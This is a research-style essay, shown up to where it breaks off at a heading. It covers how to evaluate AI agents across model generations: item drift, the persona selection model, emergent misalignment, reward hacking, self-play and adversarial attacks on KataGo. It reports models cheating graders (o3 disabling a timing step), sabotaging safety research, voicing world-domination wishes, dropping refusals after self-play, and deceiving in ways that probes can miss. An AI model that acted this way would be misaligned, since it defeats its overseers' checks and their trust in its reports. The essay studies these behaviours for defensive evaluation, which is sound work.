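Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. They want researchers to work out which traits distinguish models and build tests for those. Contreras's results suggest that new tests won't be enough if they still rely on self-description.

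Others reply that the standard is too high, because human groups often fail it too. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, cite a well-known personality questionnaire that showed only the lowest level of invariance across cultures. Researchers comparing 12 East Asian and Northern European countries also struggled to reach full invariance, but could make meaningful comparisons after adjusting some items. *GYROval* (2026) summarizes a similar debate among political scientists about surveys of values. Some consider strict invariance needlessly restrictive, while Meuleman and colleagues show that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions.

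The 12 countries had enough in common for researchers to repair the comparison item by item. The correlation that Meyer and colleagues measured had the opposite sign in models, which is a bigger problem than the imperfections it is reasonable to accept. Bai and colleagues also have a different purpose, which is to make models play human characters more realistically, and a pass-or-fail test would hide gradual progress towards that. A company deciding whether to stop reading an agent's logs needs to know whether the score currently measures what the company thinks it measures.

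Even with new tests, checking invariance would also be difficult in practice, because it takes many respondents who differ in natural ways, and models are few, related, and changed by design. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but that many derive from a handful of pre-trained ones. When Kearns analyzed leaderboard results with the standard psychological method, the main trait that emerged seemed to be little more than model size.

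Developers also train models to do better on the tests. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's total score considerably, but nobody would say its general intelligence had risen. Psychologists rarely have to account for someone modifying their respondents between tests.

### Whether an item keeps its meaning between generations

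The company wants to compare an agent from 2024 with one from 2026, which is a narrower problem than comparing models with people. Exam boards face a similar problem every year, when they replace questions that pupils have already seen but want a pass to mean what it meant before. They keep some questions, called anchor items, the same in both versions. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes the same method for models. The analyst holds the anchors' intercepts and loadings constant, so that a change in anchor scores counts as a change in the trait. The analyst then uses the anchors to put the other items on a common scale.

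Item drift happens when an item becomes easier or harder for respondents whose level of the trait hasn't changed. It happens with people too. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) compares people who had already seen at least one question from a well-known set of trick questions with people who had seen none. Two of the questions were clearly easier for the first group than for people in the second group with the same estimated level of reflectiveness.

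Suppose an agent passes a task by reporting the outcome accurately, and both agents pass 70% of a set of anchor tasks. On another task, which is impossible because a configuration file is missing, the pass rate rises from 60% to 90%.

The odds of passing that task went from 3:2 to 9:1, a sixfold increase. In the simplest version of the model that Rivera and colleagues used, where items differ only in difficulty, a general improvement in honesty would multiply the odds on every item by the same amount. The odds on a typical anchor would have risen from 7:3 to 14:1, a pass rate of 93%. The anchors stayed at 70%, so the increase must come from something specific to this task rather than a general improvement in honesty.

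The new agent may have improved because the developer trained it on tasks with missing files, in which case the improvement is real but may not extend to skipped checks or deleted data. The task may also have leaked into the training data. Or the new agent's software may now display a large error message when a file is missing, so that reporting accurately takes less honesty than it used to. The task would then no longer test the same thing, even though its wording is the same. The difference could also be due to chance. If each agent tried the task only 20 times, luck would produce a change from 12 passes to 18 about 6% of the time, so a company that looks through 40 tasks should expect to find a couple of differences like it.

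This reasoning depends on the anchors being stable, which a constant 70% doesn't prove. Training could have made half of them easier and the other half harder. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) points out that when any two model versions are compared, the same average change can come from a small gain everywhere, a large gain on a few items, or gains that outweigh losses. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a method that discards anchors with unreliable estimates and then needs the rest to be stable only as a group. But if training has pushed most of the anchors in the same direction, no calculation on the scores alone will reveal it.

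Testers can also give both versions of a test to the same models. According to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), researchers can use this method to link two versions of METR's time-horizon measure, which estimates how long a task AI can complete, but only seven models have taken both. The paper recommends choosing shared models or items that cover the whole range of scores and several model families.

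The judge model can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of human-labeled examples. If the judge starts scoring these differently, it has changed. The company could use the reports that its own staff marked in 2024.

### What researchers have tested across generations

For abilities, at least one study has tested invariance over time directly. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the results of 66 models on 1,055 competitive programming problems that people had labeled easy, medium or hard. It estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then checked whether the model did as well as expected on the hard ones. Models released after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, did better than expected. Under the study's most conservative assumption, their odds of solving a hard problem were about 1.5 times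 what their estimated ability predicted, which raises the success rate from roughly 18% to 25%.

So the hard problems departed modestly from invariance. In METR's data, which Meng and colleagues also analyzed, a single rising ability explained most of what looked like a special gain on harder tasks. Their result applies only to competitive programming, and it can't show that reasoning training was the cause, because many other things changed in the same period.

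Other studies have looked at abilities over time. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) cites one titled *Benchmark drift*, on how stable item parameters such as difficulty are across generations of models on a public leaderboard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined whether scores on four benchmarks rise and fall together. One underlying factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, so this drop is weak evidence that the relationship among the scores changed.

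There seems to be no published test of whether conduct scores mean the same thing across model generations. The closest is *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety to three generations of four open model lines. Scores moved by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 points expected from sampling noise, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were modified.

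These results are a good reason not to apply an old score to a new model, but they don't show whether the models changed or the questions stopped measuring what they were meant to. Qwen's truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7% in a single generation. The newer model may have been less truthful, or it may have learned to write longer explanations and lost marks because its replies were cut off before the answer. One of the three prompt formats invited the models to reason before answering, and the researchers cut every reply off at 64 tokens (roughly 50 words).

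The answers to individual questions might settle this, but Fan and colleagues didn't keep them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish such data. Anyone can still download these Qwen models and run the questions again, but that isn't possible with a closed model once its developer withdraws it. The company should therefore save its 2024 agent's result on every task before then.

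## Predicting failures from training: the case that they stay human-like

Comparing scores across generations can show that an agent has changed without showing how. An evaluator with some knowledge of the agent's training can also try to predict its failures from that training. One theory holds that these failures should still be human-like, because post-training refines a character that the model learned from human text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) name the theory and make the fullest case for it in *The Persona Selection Model*. If they are right, evaluations built around human-like failures could stay valid through large changes in training.

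### Training as evidence about a character

A model that predicts text well has to keep track of who is speaking. Suppose that in a story, Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue the story, the model needs some representation of David's ambitions and what he is hiding. Marks and colleagues call such simulated characters personas, and they include real people, fictional characters and the AIs of science fiction. Post-training adjusts one persona, the Assistant, who answers the user in a chat.

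The theory predicts that training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer in that situation. In statistical terms, the model starts with several hypotheses about who the Assistant is. Each training example strengthens the hypotheses that predicted the answer and weakens the others.

Suppose the training examples show the Assistant putting a security flaw into code when the user only wanted working code. With invented numbers, Bayes' rule gives the following:

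| The Assistant is | Before training | Chance of writing the flaw unasked | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 0.1% | 9% | 0.03% |
| Careless | 9% | 5% | 43% | 8% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% | 92% |

Malice is the least likely hypothesis at first, but after two examples it is by far the most likely, because a malicious programmer would write such a flaw ten times as often as a careless one. If the user had asked for the flaw, perhaps to teach a security class, all three characters would have written it and the percentages would have stayed the same. Real training doesn't literally perform this calculation, and its effects are usually less dramatic. But the example shows how a model can learn different things from the same code, depending on what the user asked for.

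The LessWrong forum version of *The Persona Selection Model* also lists what the theory doesn't claim. The Assistant need not be a single consistent character, since the conversation affects which version of it appears. Models can learn new skills in post-training, and they sometimes fall out of character. The paper leaves open whether the Assistant's character explains everything a model does.

### Narrow training with broad effects

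The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in many other ways. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a small set of examples, to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. In conversations unrelated to code, the models' answers then included wishes to harm people or take over the world.

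In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four model families. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. Before fine-tuning, all four models averaged between 89 and 93. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 fell to 42 and the others to between 54 and 68. Versions trained on secure code scored 21 to 52 points higher than those trained on insecure code, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the drop.

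Betley and colleagues also ran a control that fits the theory well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Other researchers have since turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the bad behavior to the training prompts, so that a character who writes insecure code is only following instructions.

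The effect extends beyond malice. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. It claimed that the United States had 38 states, which someone who used those names would probably believe.

In these experiments, researchers chose the examples that the models imitated. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) instead studied reward hacking, in which a model learns during RL to cheat for high scores. This is closer to how the company's 2026 agent might have learned to recognize its checks. According to Anthropic's short companion article *The persona selection model*, a version of Claude that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, the model no longer expressed that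 desire.

If the company's new agent cheats on checks, the theory predicts that it will probably misbehave in other recognizable ways too, so a broad audit has a good chance of catching it. But inoculation prompting may remove those other signs and leave some of the cheating. If the developer used training prompts that told the agent to pass the checks by any means, the agent could keep cheating while otherwise behaving well. The company should therefore ask the developer how it described shortcuts in its training prompts.

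How far a bad behavior spreads also depends on the persona the model was playing when it learned it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained models to reward-hack under a prefix that set up a persona such as "Competitor", then measured how narrowly the behavior stayed within that context. This narrowness fell from 34.6 percentage points to 2.0 when they first trained the model to respond under the prefix much as it did by default. So an agent that learns to cheat while playing an unusual role may cheat only in that role, and an ordinary audit could miss it.

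### Bad characters inside the model

If the theory is right, the internal activity of a misaligned model should resemble that of a model reading or writing about bad people. Researchers can break this activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear when a text involves a particular idea. They can also strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs, which is called steering.

Marks and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues (2025) of the internal features of GPT-4o versions with emergent misalignment. One feature controlled the misalignment more than any other, and steering it could make the bad behavior more or less common. The same feature responded to quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, so fine-tuning seems to have drawn on an existing idea of a bad character instead of creating a new one.

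Later experiments support this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered individual features in four open-weight models. Steering induced misalignment in up to 62% of answers from previously aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data relied on the same small set of internal directions, which existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without the bad training raised it to as much as 45.4%.

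Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on relevant human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had produced from the same content did. A theory about characters learned from human text doesn't obviously predict this difference. Either the format of the data or the way models phrase things must also matter.

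The Assistant character seems to derive from human ones. In research published by Anthropic, three open-weight models played 275 characters, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost, while researchers recorded the models' internal activity. The characters differed most along a direction the researchers call the Assistant axis, which reflects how much a character resembles the Assistant. Consultants and analysts were at one end, and ghosts and hermits at the other. The researchers found a very similar axis in versions of some of the models that had only been through pre-training, where it was associated with people such as therapists and coaches.

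Pushing models towards the Assistant end of the axis also made harmful answers less common when the researchers tried 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A gentler method, which only kept activity within its normal range, cut harmful answers by about half without reducing the models' abilities.

Models also drifted along the axis without anyone attacking them. They stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding but moved away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the models to reflect on their own nature. A coding test may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model treats a user in distress.

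### What this would mean for testing

The theory gives evaluators two reasons for optimism. First, Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which people already know how to look for. Second, probes for human traits should work on models. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal activity. If a model represents its own deception much as it represents deception in a novel, researchers can build the probe from examples in human text. Anthropic already uses probes for deception and other traits in its pre-release audits.

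Some evidence suggests that such concepts carry over. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detected emotion equally well in models before and after post-training. But detecting emotion in a text is very different from detecting an agent's own misconduct.

The company could run a deception probe while its agent writes reports. This would help if the agent represented its cheating as something to hide. But if the agent had learned in training that recognizing the checks was a normal way to finish a task, the probe might detect nothing, because the agent wouldn't represent what it was doing as deception.

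More generally, Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that emerge in post-training. Current tools would then find mainly inherited features, whatever the true proportion, and make the theory look better supported than it is. They call this a streetlight effect. One study they cite found that under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. This is reassuring only if the tools find both kinds equally well, and even a few new features could matter a great deal. Some of the new features found so far involve refusals and responses to false information, which many safety tests measure.

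### Explaining the odd mistakes

Some AI failures look nothing like human ones. Models with advanced mathematical skills have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that it does, told the user that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests.

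Marks and colleagues explain these as failures of acting. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the right answer. Similarly, a model may be trying to play a knowledgeable Assistant but be unable to do it well. For 3 + 5 = 8, they guess that the model has two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one who is knowledgeable and one who says "No" to suspiciously easy questions. They think the gibberish works by exploiting something like a software bug. Once it has forced the reply to begin with "Sure", the most plausible continuation is to comply.

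The theory could be impossible to refute if it counts human-like behavior as good acting and everything else as bad acting. Marks and colleagues say that text would count against it if the text served some purpose other than portraying the character, such as an author hiding coded messages in the dialogue. But it is hard to tell from a transcript whether a strange answer has a hidden purpose or is just a mistake.

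The explanation would be easier to test if it came with predictions. For example, if the model misjudges whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger because it lacks an ability, it should make the same mistake when writing other knowledgeable characters, and the mistake should become rarer as models improve. A lack of ability would be a poor explanation for a strange behavior that appears only when the model writes as the Assistant, earns reward in training and becomes more common in more capable models.

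A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Persona Selection Model* raises a similar objection about emergent misalignment. The commenter argues that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if training on such code had only made models careless, supporters of the theory could have claimed that as a success too. One of the authors replies that the training examples look much worse than ordinary carelessness. The author estimates that about a sixth of them include an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. The author adds that the theory only requires malicious behavior to become more common.

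The table of invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. If careless programmers wrote such flaws as often as malicious ones, the Assistant would end up with about a 90% chance of being careless and a 10% chance of being malicious. Malice would still become ten times as likely as before, as the author's reply requires, but most of the change would be towards carelessness, as the commenter expected. So the theory predicts the direction of the change more firmly than its size, which depends on a judgment about the data that nobody seems to have written down in advance. The commenter concedes that the bird names are harder to explain away, and asks for surprising predictions made before the results are known.

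Even if bad acting is the right explanation, it doesn't help an evaluator much, because the theory predicts human-like intentions but allows for any failure that a lack of ability might cause. If the company's agent deletes a customer's files because it misread a folder name in a way no person would, the failure is consistent with the theory, but the evaluation has still missed it.

### Who is in charge

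Whether testing the Assistant is enough also depends on whether anything else in the model has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system running a simulation. It has no goals of its own, so any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other end, it is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction. The model would then have alien goals and play the Assistant only as long as that serves them.

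An intermediate view is that training adds a router, a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training rewards the model for being knowledgeable but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the user still gets a false impression, but no character has lied, and a probe for lying might detect nothing. A commenter on LessWrong suggests testing this by training a probe on ordinary deception by the Assistant and checking whether it also detects deception produced by a router.

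The goals may also belong to another character who is playing the Assistant, or to the story as a whole. A model might write the Assistant into a plot in which a helpful AI gradually becomes corrupt, even though the character doesn't plan this. A test that covers only the early part of the story would show a well-behaved Assistant.

Marks and colleagues ran an experiment to make these views more concrete. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability question about dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model had to complete the message, including the result of the flip. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It consistently favored the side assigned to the task it preferred across 50 versions of the experiment, which used different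 tasks and swapped heads and tails. The version with only pre-training usually gave each side about a 50% chance.

A neutral simulator should have treated the coin as fair, so this result counts against the strictest operating-system view. Every other view can explain it. The model itself may have preferences, it may have learned to write stories that turn out the way the Assistant wants, or other characters may have picked up the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues accept that the experiment does little to distinguish between these explanations.

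The result also matters for Petri audits, in which another model invents the events around the target. If a post-trained model biases a coin flip towards its preferred outcome, it might bias these events too, and the target would then face more favourable events in the audit than outside it.

### How the theory has held up

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that the Assistant's character explains most of a model's behavior. First, post-training may mainly bring out abilities the model already had, although the studies they cite disagree. Second, reusing a character is an easy way for a model to do what it is trained to do, just as evolution turned the same limb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Neither reason is conclusive, because RL can produce skilled play in chess and Go without any human examples.

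Developers scaled up post-training substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues say they did not find that the theory became a weaker predictor. But they describe this as an intuition and report no measurements. They also think that much more post-training could give models goals that don't belong to any persona, and that the theory could become substantially less useful.

One LessWrong commenter instead expects an outcome like the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress in which RL gradually distorts the Assistant, for example by changing what it counts as honest. The AI might then sincerely describe itself as honest and still mislead people. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues more broadly that the theory does not fully explain how AI behaves now or will behave in future.

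Other critics think characters are the wrong explanation even for today's results. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should explain emergent misalignment through the similarity of training data and stop anthropomorphizing models. On that account, bad behavior would spread to situations that the model treats as similar to those in training, whether or not the same behaviors occur together in people.

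Costa and Vicente propose that insecure-code training also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its characters also gave less consistent answers when asked the same question again. A misaligned model may therefore be less predictable than a coherent villain, which would make human intuitions about villains less useful.

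*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that a model can pick up a single bad habit while the rest of its character stays the same. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving each other advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. An audit with only polite users would have missed this behavior.

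The Assistant was more likely to copy characters who resembled it. When helpful characters habitually mentioned bees and dismissive characters habitually mentioned crows, it picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. The researchers also swapped the habits to check that bees weren't simply easier to learn. This supports the idea that models represent the Assistant much as they represent people. But the researchers say their results complicate the theory, because the stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant and nobody in human text is likely to have had such arbitrary habits.

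*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which a fine-tuned model shows a persona in situations like its training often has a regular relationship to the rate in other situations. An evaluator might therefore be able to estimate one rate from the other. However, unsafe behavior spread more when fine-tuning changed only the network's earlier layers than when it changed only the later ones, so an evaluator would need to know more than the persona to predict how far it spreads.

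In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether traits that go together in people also go together in models. They strengthened 24 traits, such as honesty, spitefulness and power-seeking, one at a time in three models. They used four methods: instructing the model, showing it eight examples, fine-tuning it on 50 examples, and RL with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward. After each run they measured how the other traits had changed. They also had Claude Opus 5.5 predict these changes from how similar traits correlate in people.

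For fine-tuning, the human-based predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.32, which is better than chance. The traits also formed three similar groups in all three models, and one of these groups combined honesty and humility with cooperation. But the effects of the same fine-tuning on the other models predicted the changes much better, at 0.71. Even a forecast that ignored which trait the researchers had trained, and used the average effect of training the others, reached 0.58.

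Some changes were the opposite of what human psychology suggests. Training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable, less caring towards users and more willing to help with harmful requests. An evaluator who assumed that a cooperative model was also safe would have been wrong. Each experiment was run only once, and the training examples may have hinted at several traits at once, so individual changes could be misleading.

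Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". For example, it doesn't explain why the training method matters. Fine-tuning and RL aimed at the same traits changed other traits differently, and the correlation between the two sets of changes was only 0.42. The RL runs lasted at most 15 steps and rewarded the trait itself, whereas the company's agent went through heavy RL with graders that mostly checked whether its code worked.

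## Predicting failures from training: what RL, self-play and model-written data change

The persona selection model predicts human-like failures because language models learn their characters from human text. Newer training methods replace some of the human contribution to training, and each replacement could introduce failures that no human character would have.

| Method | What people no longer supply | How failures could change |
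|---|---|---|
| RL with automatic graders | Demonstrations of how to do a task, and judgment of the result | The model may learn any method that passes the grader, including ones no person would use |
| Self-play | Tasks or opponents | The model gets no practice in situations it never creates for itself |
| Model-written text | Part of the text the model learns from | The model may pick up another model's quirks |
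| Model-written grades | The judgment of human raters | The model may learn to exploit mistakes that human raters wouldn't make |

Developers usually apply these methods to a model already trained on a huge amount of human text, which may limit all of these effects.

### Rewards that fit more than one goal

An automatic grader rewards results, and several different goals can lead to the same result. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* gives the example of a game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin that is always on the right of the screen. The agent may learn to go right instead, and its score won't reveal this until someone moves the coin. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

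The company's coding agent could have the same problem. If training rewarded reports that matched the logs, the agent may have learned to repeat the log instead of reporting what it did. Both behaviors produce the same report when the log is complete, so the company can't use the 40 impossible tasks to determine which one the agent learned. It could instead leave some of the agent's actions out of the log, record them separately, and check whether the agent still reports them.

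Agents can also raise their scores by interfering with the grader. ICLR Blogposts describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 searched the running program for answers the scoring system had already computed. The model also disabled a step that the timing depended on, which made its code seem to run almost infinitely fast. Early in its training, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote placeholder phrases where the rules called for reasoning.

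People would recognize all of this as cheating or cutting corners. The rest of an agent's behavior may then get worse, as a person's might, but that seems to depend partly on how the training prompts described such shortcuts.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Better graders wouldn't remove every strange failure. In Go, the rules determine who wins, and programs trained by self-play have been far stronger than people for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained the adversary against fixed copies of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

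The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games early, when the adversary was ahead on points. After blocking this, they trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won all 1,000 games against a KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. When KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 97% of games. Even when KataGo used 10 million steps per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

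Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

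People who are good enough at Go to beat professionals can also see when a ring of stones is in danger, but KataGo had the first skill without the second. People had been playing against KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found this weakness. All that play amounted to a very large behavioral evaluation, but strong opponents had no reason to try a strategy that loses to amateurs.

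KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions with a ring attack under way. The original adversary then won almost no games, but after further training it used a slightly different ring attack and won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough repairs by training new adversaries against each. In every case KataGo or its replacement used 65,536 search steps per move:

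| Repair | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Much more practice on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn | 42% |
| A new program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. The program trained for nine rounds could beat all the earlier attackers. A separate adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 steps, but only 4% at 4,096. Most successful attacks were still ring attacks, though, with variations that people find subtle and no harder to defend against. One adversary also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit.

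A tester who repeated the original attack on a repaired program would have concluded that the weakness was gone. The company could make the same mistake if it finds that its agent cheats on certain checks, asks the developer to fix this, and then reruns them. It would need new checks, preferably written by someone who is trying to make the repaired agent cheat.

It isn't clear how much self-play contributes to these failures. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the original type of network as the cause. They suspect self-play because a system that trains against copies of itself may never face an attack on a weakness they all share. But they can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. Image classifiers, which usually learn from pictures labeled by people rather than through self-play, can also make bizarre mistakes when someone alters a picture in a particular way.

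### Self-play in language models

Language models usually practice by setting themselves tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe a system in which one model alternates between two roles:

1. As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice, to check that it works and gives the same output both times.
3. As the solver, the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
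4. Python checks the answer, and RL strengthens whatever earned a reward in either role.

The solver receives a reward for a correct answer. The proposer receives nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise receives 1 minus the solver's success rate. For example, if the solver gets a task right in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75. This rule encourages the proposer to write tasks that are hard but possible.

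The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input, and they say the system would have worked without it. After this training, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

However, "zero" refers only to the practice tasks. The model had already learned from human text in pre-training, and people had chosen Python, the types of task and the rewards. This human input is the main reason to be careful with the comparison to Go. KataGo learned from its own games, without any written warnings about rings of stones, whereas a language model's training text covers many of the mistakes that people warn each other about.

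Pre-training also affects what models practice in self-play. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models generate 1,000 requests each without any examples. The models produced markedly different kinds of requests, which the researchers attribute to differences in pre-training. When the models were given examples, their requests became more like those examples. An evaluator who can see the examples that started a self-play run therefore has some idea of what the model practiced.

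The strangest behavior that Zhao and colleagues report came from a version of Llama 3.1, whose reasoning included an aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and say they saw several, but give no rate. The sentence is alarming, but it also sounds like a science-fiction villain, so self-play may only have brought out a character the model had already learned.

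In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested conduct more systematically by comparing Absolute Zero models before and after self-play. All of the models became less safe on standard tests, such as whether a model complies with harmful requests. The researchers also repeated the training for 200 steps with two models, measured safety every 10 steps, and found that it declined gradually. A different self-trained agent, which operates a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

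These failures suggest that a test result from before self-play is weak evidence of how the model behaves afterwards. They don't support the idea that self-play makes existing tests useless, because those tests can detect them. Comparing the model before and after self-play can't show whether the self-written tasks caused the decline or whether any long period of training on code would have done the same.

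Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of task. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimization problem in words, along with the mathematics and code for solving it, and the solver sees only the words. *SPADE* (2026) lists other variants, including one in which a model plays a word game against itself and another in which it judges its own answers. But Yu and colleagues surveyed the research and found that most of it still concerned areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Most of this research therefore does not show how self-play would affect a model's honesty or its treatment of users.

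*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to the situation in Go. It started with two untrained networks, a generator that wrote programs for a very simple computer and a learner that tried to predict the programs' output. The researchers rewarded the generator for programs that continued the direction in which the learner had recently been improving. Rewarding difficulty alone would have failed, because random output is hard to predict but teaches the learner nothing.

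With more computing power, the learner became better at predicting English text, images and music, although it had never trained on any of them. The researchers did, however, use scores on real text and DNA to choose some training settings. Such a model has no human characters to draw on, so the persona selection model wouldn't apply to it. But it only predicts data and is far from being an assistant. If developers built assistants this way, evaluators would have much more reason to expect failures like KataGo's.

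### When the model agrees with itself

Self-play can also go wrong when nothing outside the model checks its work. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the output of programs it had written itself. In some runs, they rewarded the model for correct answers. In others, the model answered each question 16 times, and they gave higher rewards to answers that matched the rest, whether or not they were right. They also varied whether a filter removed programs that crashed or gave different outputs each time.

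The model started at about 14% accuracy. With the filter, it reached 67–71%, even when its only reward was for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every type of reward. When the reward was for agreement, the model ended up giving the same answer nearly every time and was almost always wrong. This happened faster when the proposer's reward depended on the true answers, apparently because the proposer then produced cleaner tasks, on which the solver could more easily agree with itself.

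People also become confident in shared mistakes, but a programmer who became this bad at reading programs would notice something was wrong. A tester who only repeated the same question would have given the model the highest score for consistency.

A broad average could also have hidden the problem. When the filter let through 40% of the faulty programs, accuracy had already collapsed on the kind of task the model was practicing, but average accuracy across several kinds of task was still close to its starting level.

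Even tasks with correct answers can become less useful. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that in *R-Zero*, another self-play system, question variety fell from 35 to below 20 on a measure of word combinations within 50 training steps. The questions also became longer without requiring better reasoning. A small amount of human-written material prevented both problems. *R-Diverse* (2026) warns of a "diversity illusion", in which self-written tasks seem more varied than they are. A model could then practice a great deal and still have large gaps.

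### How much RL adds to a model

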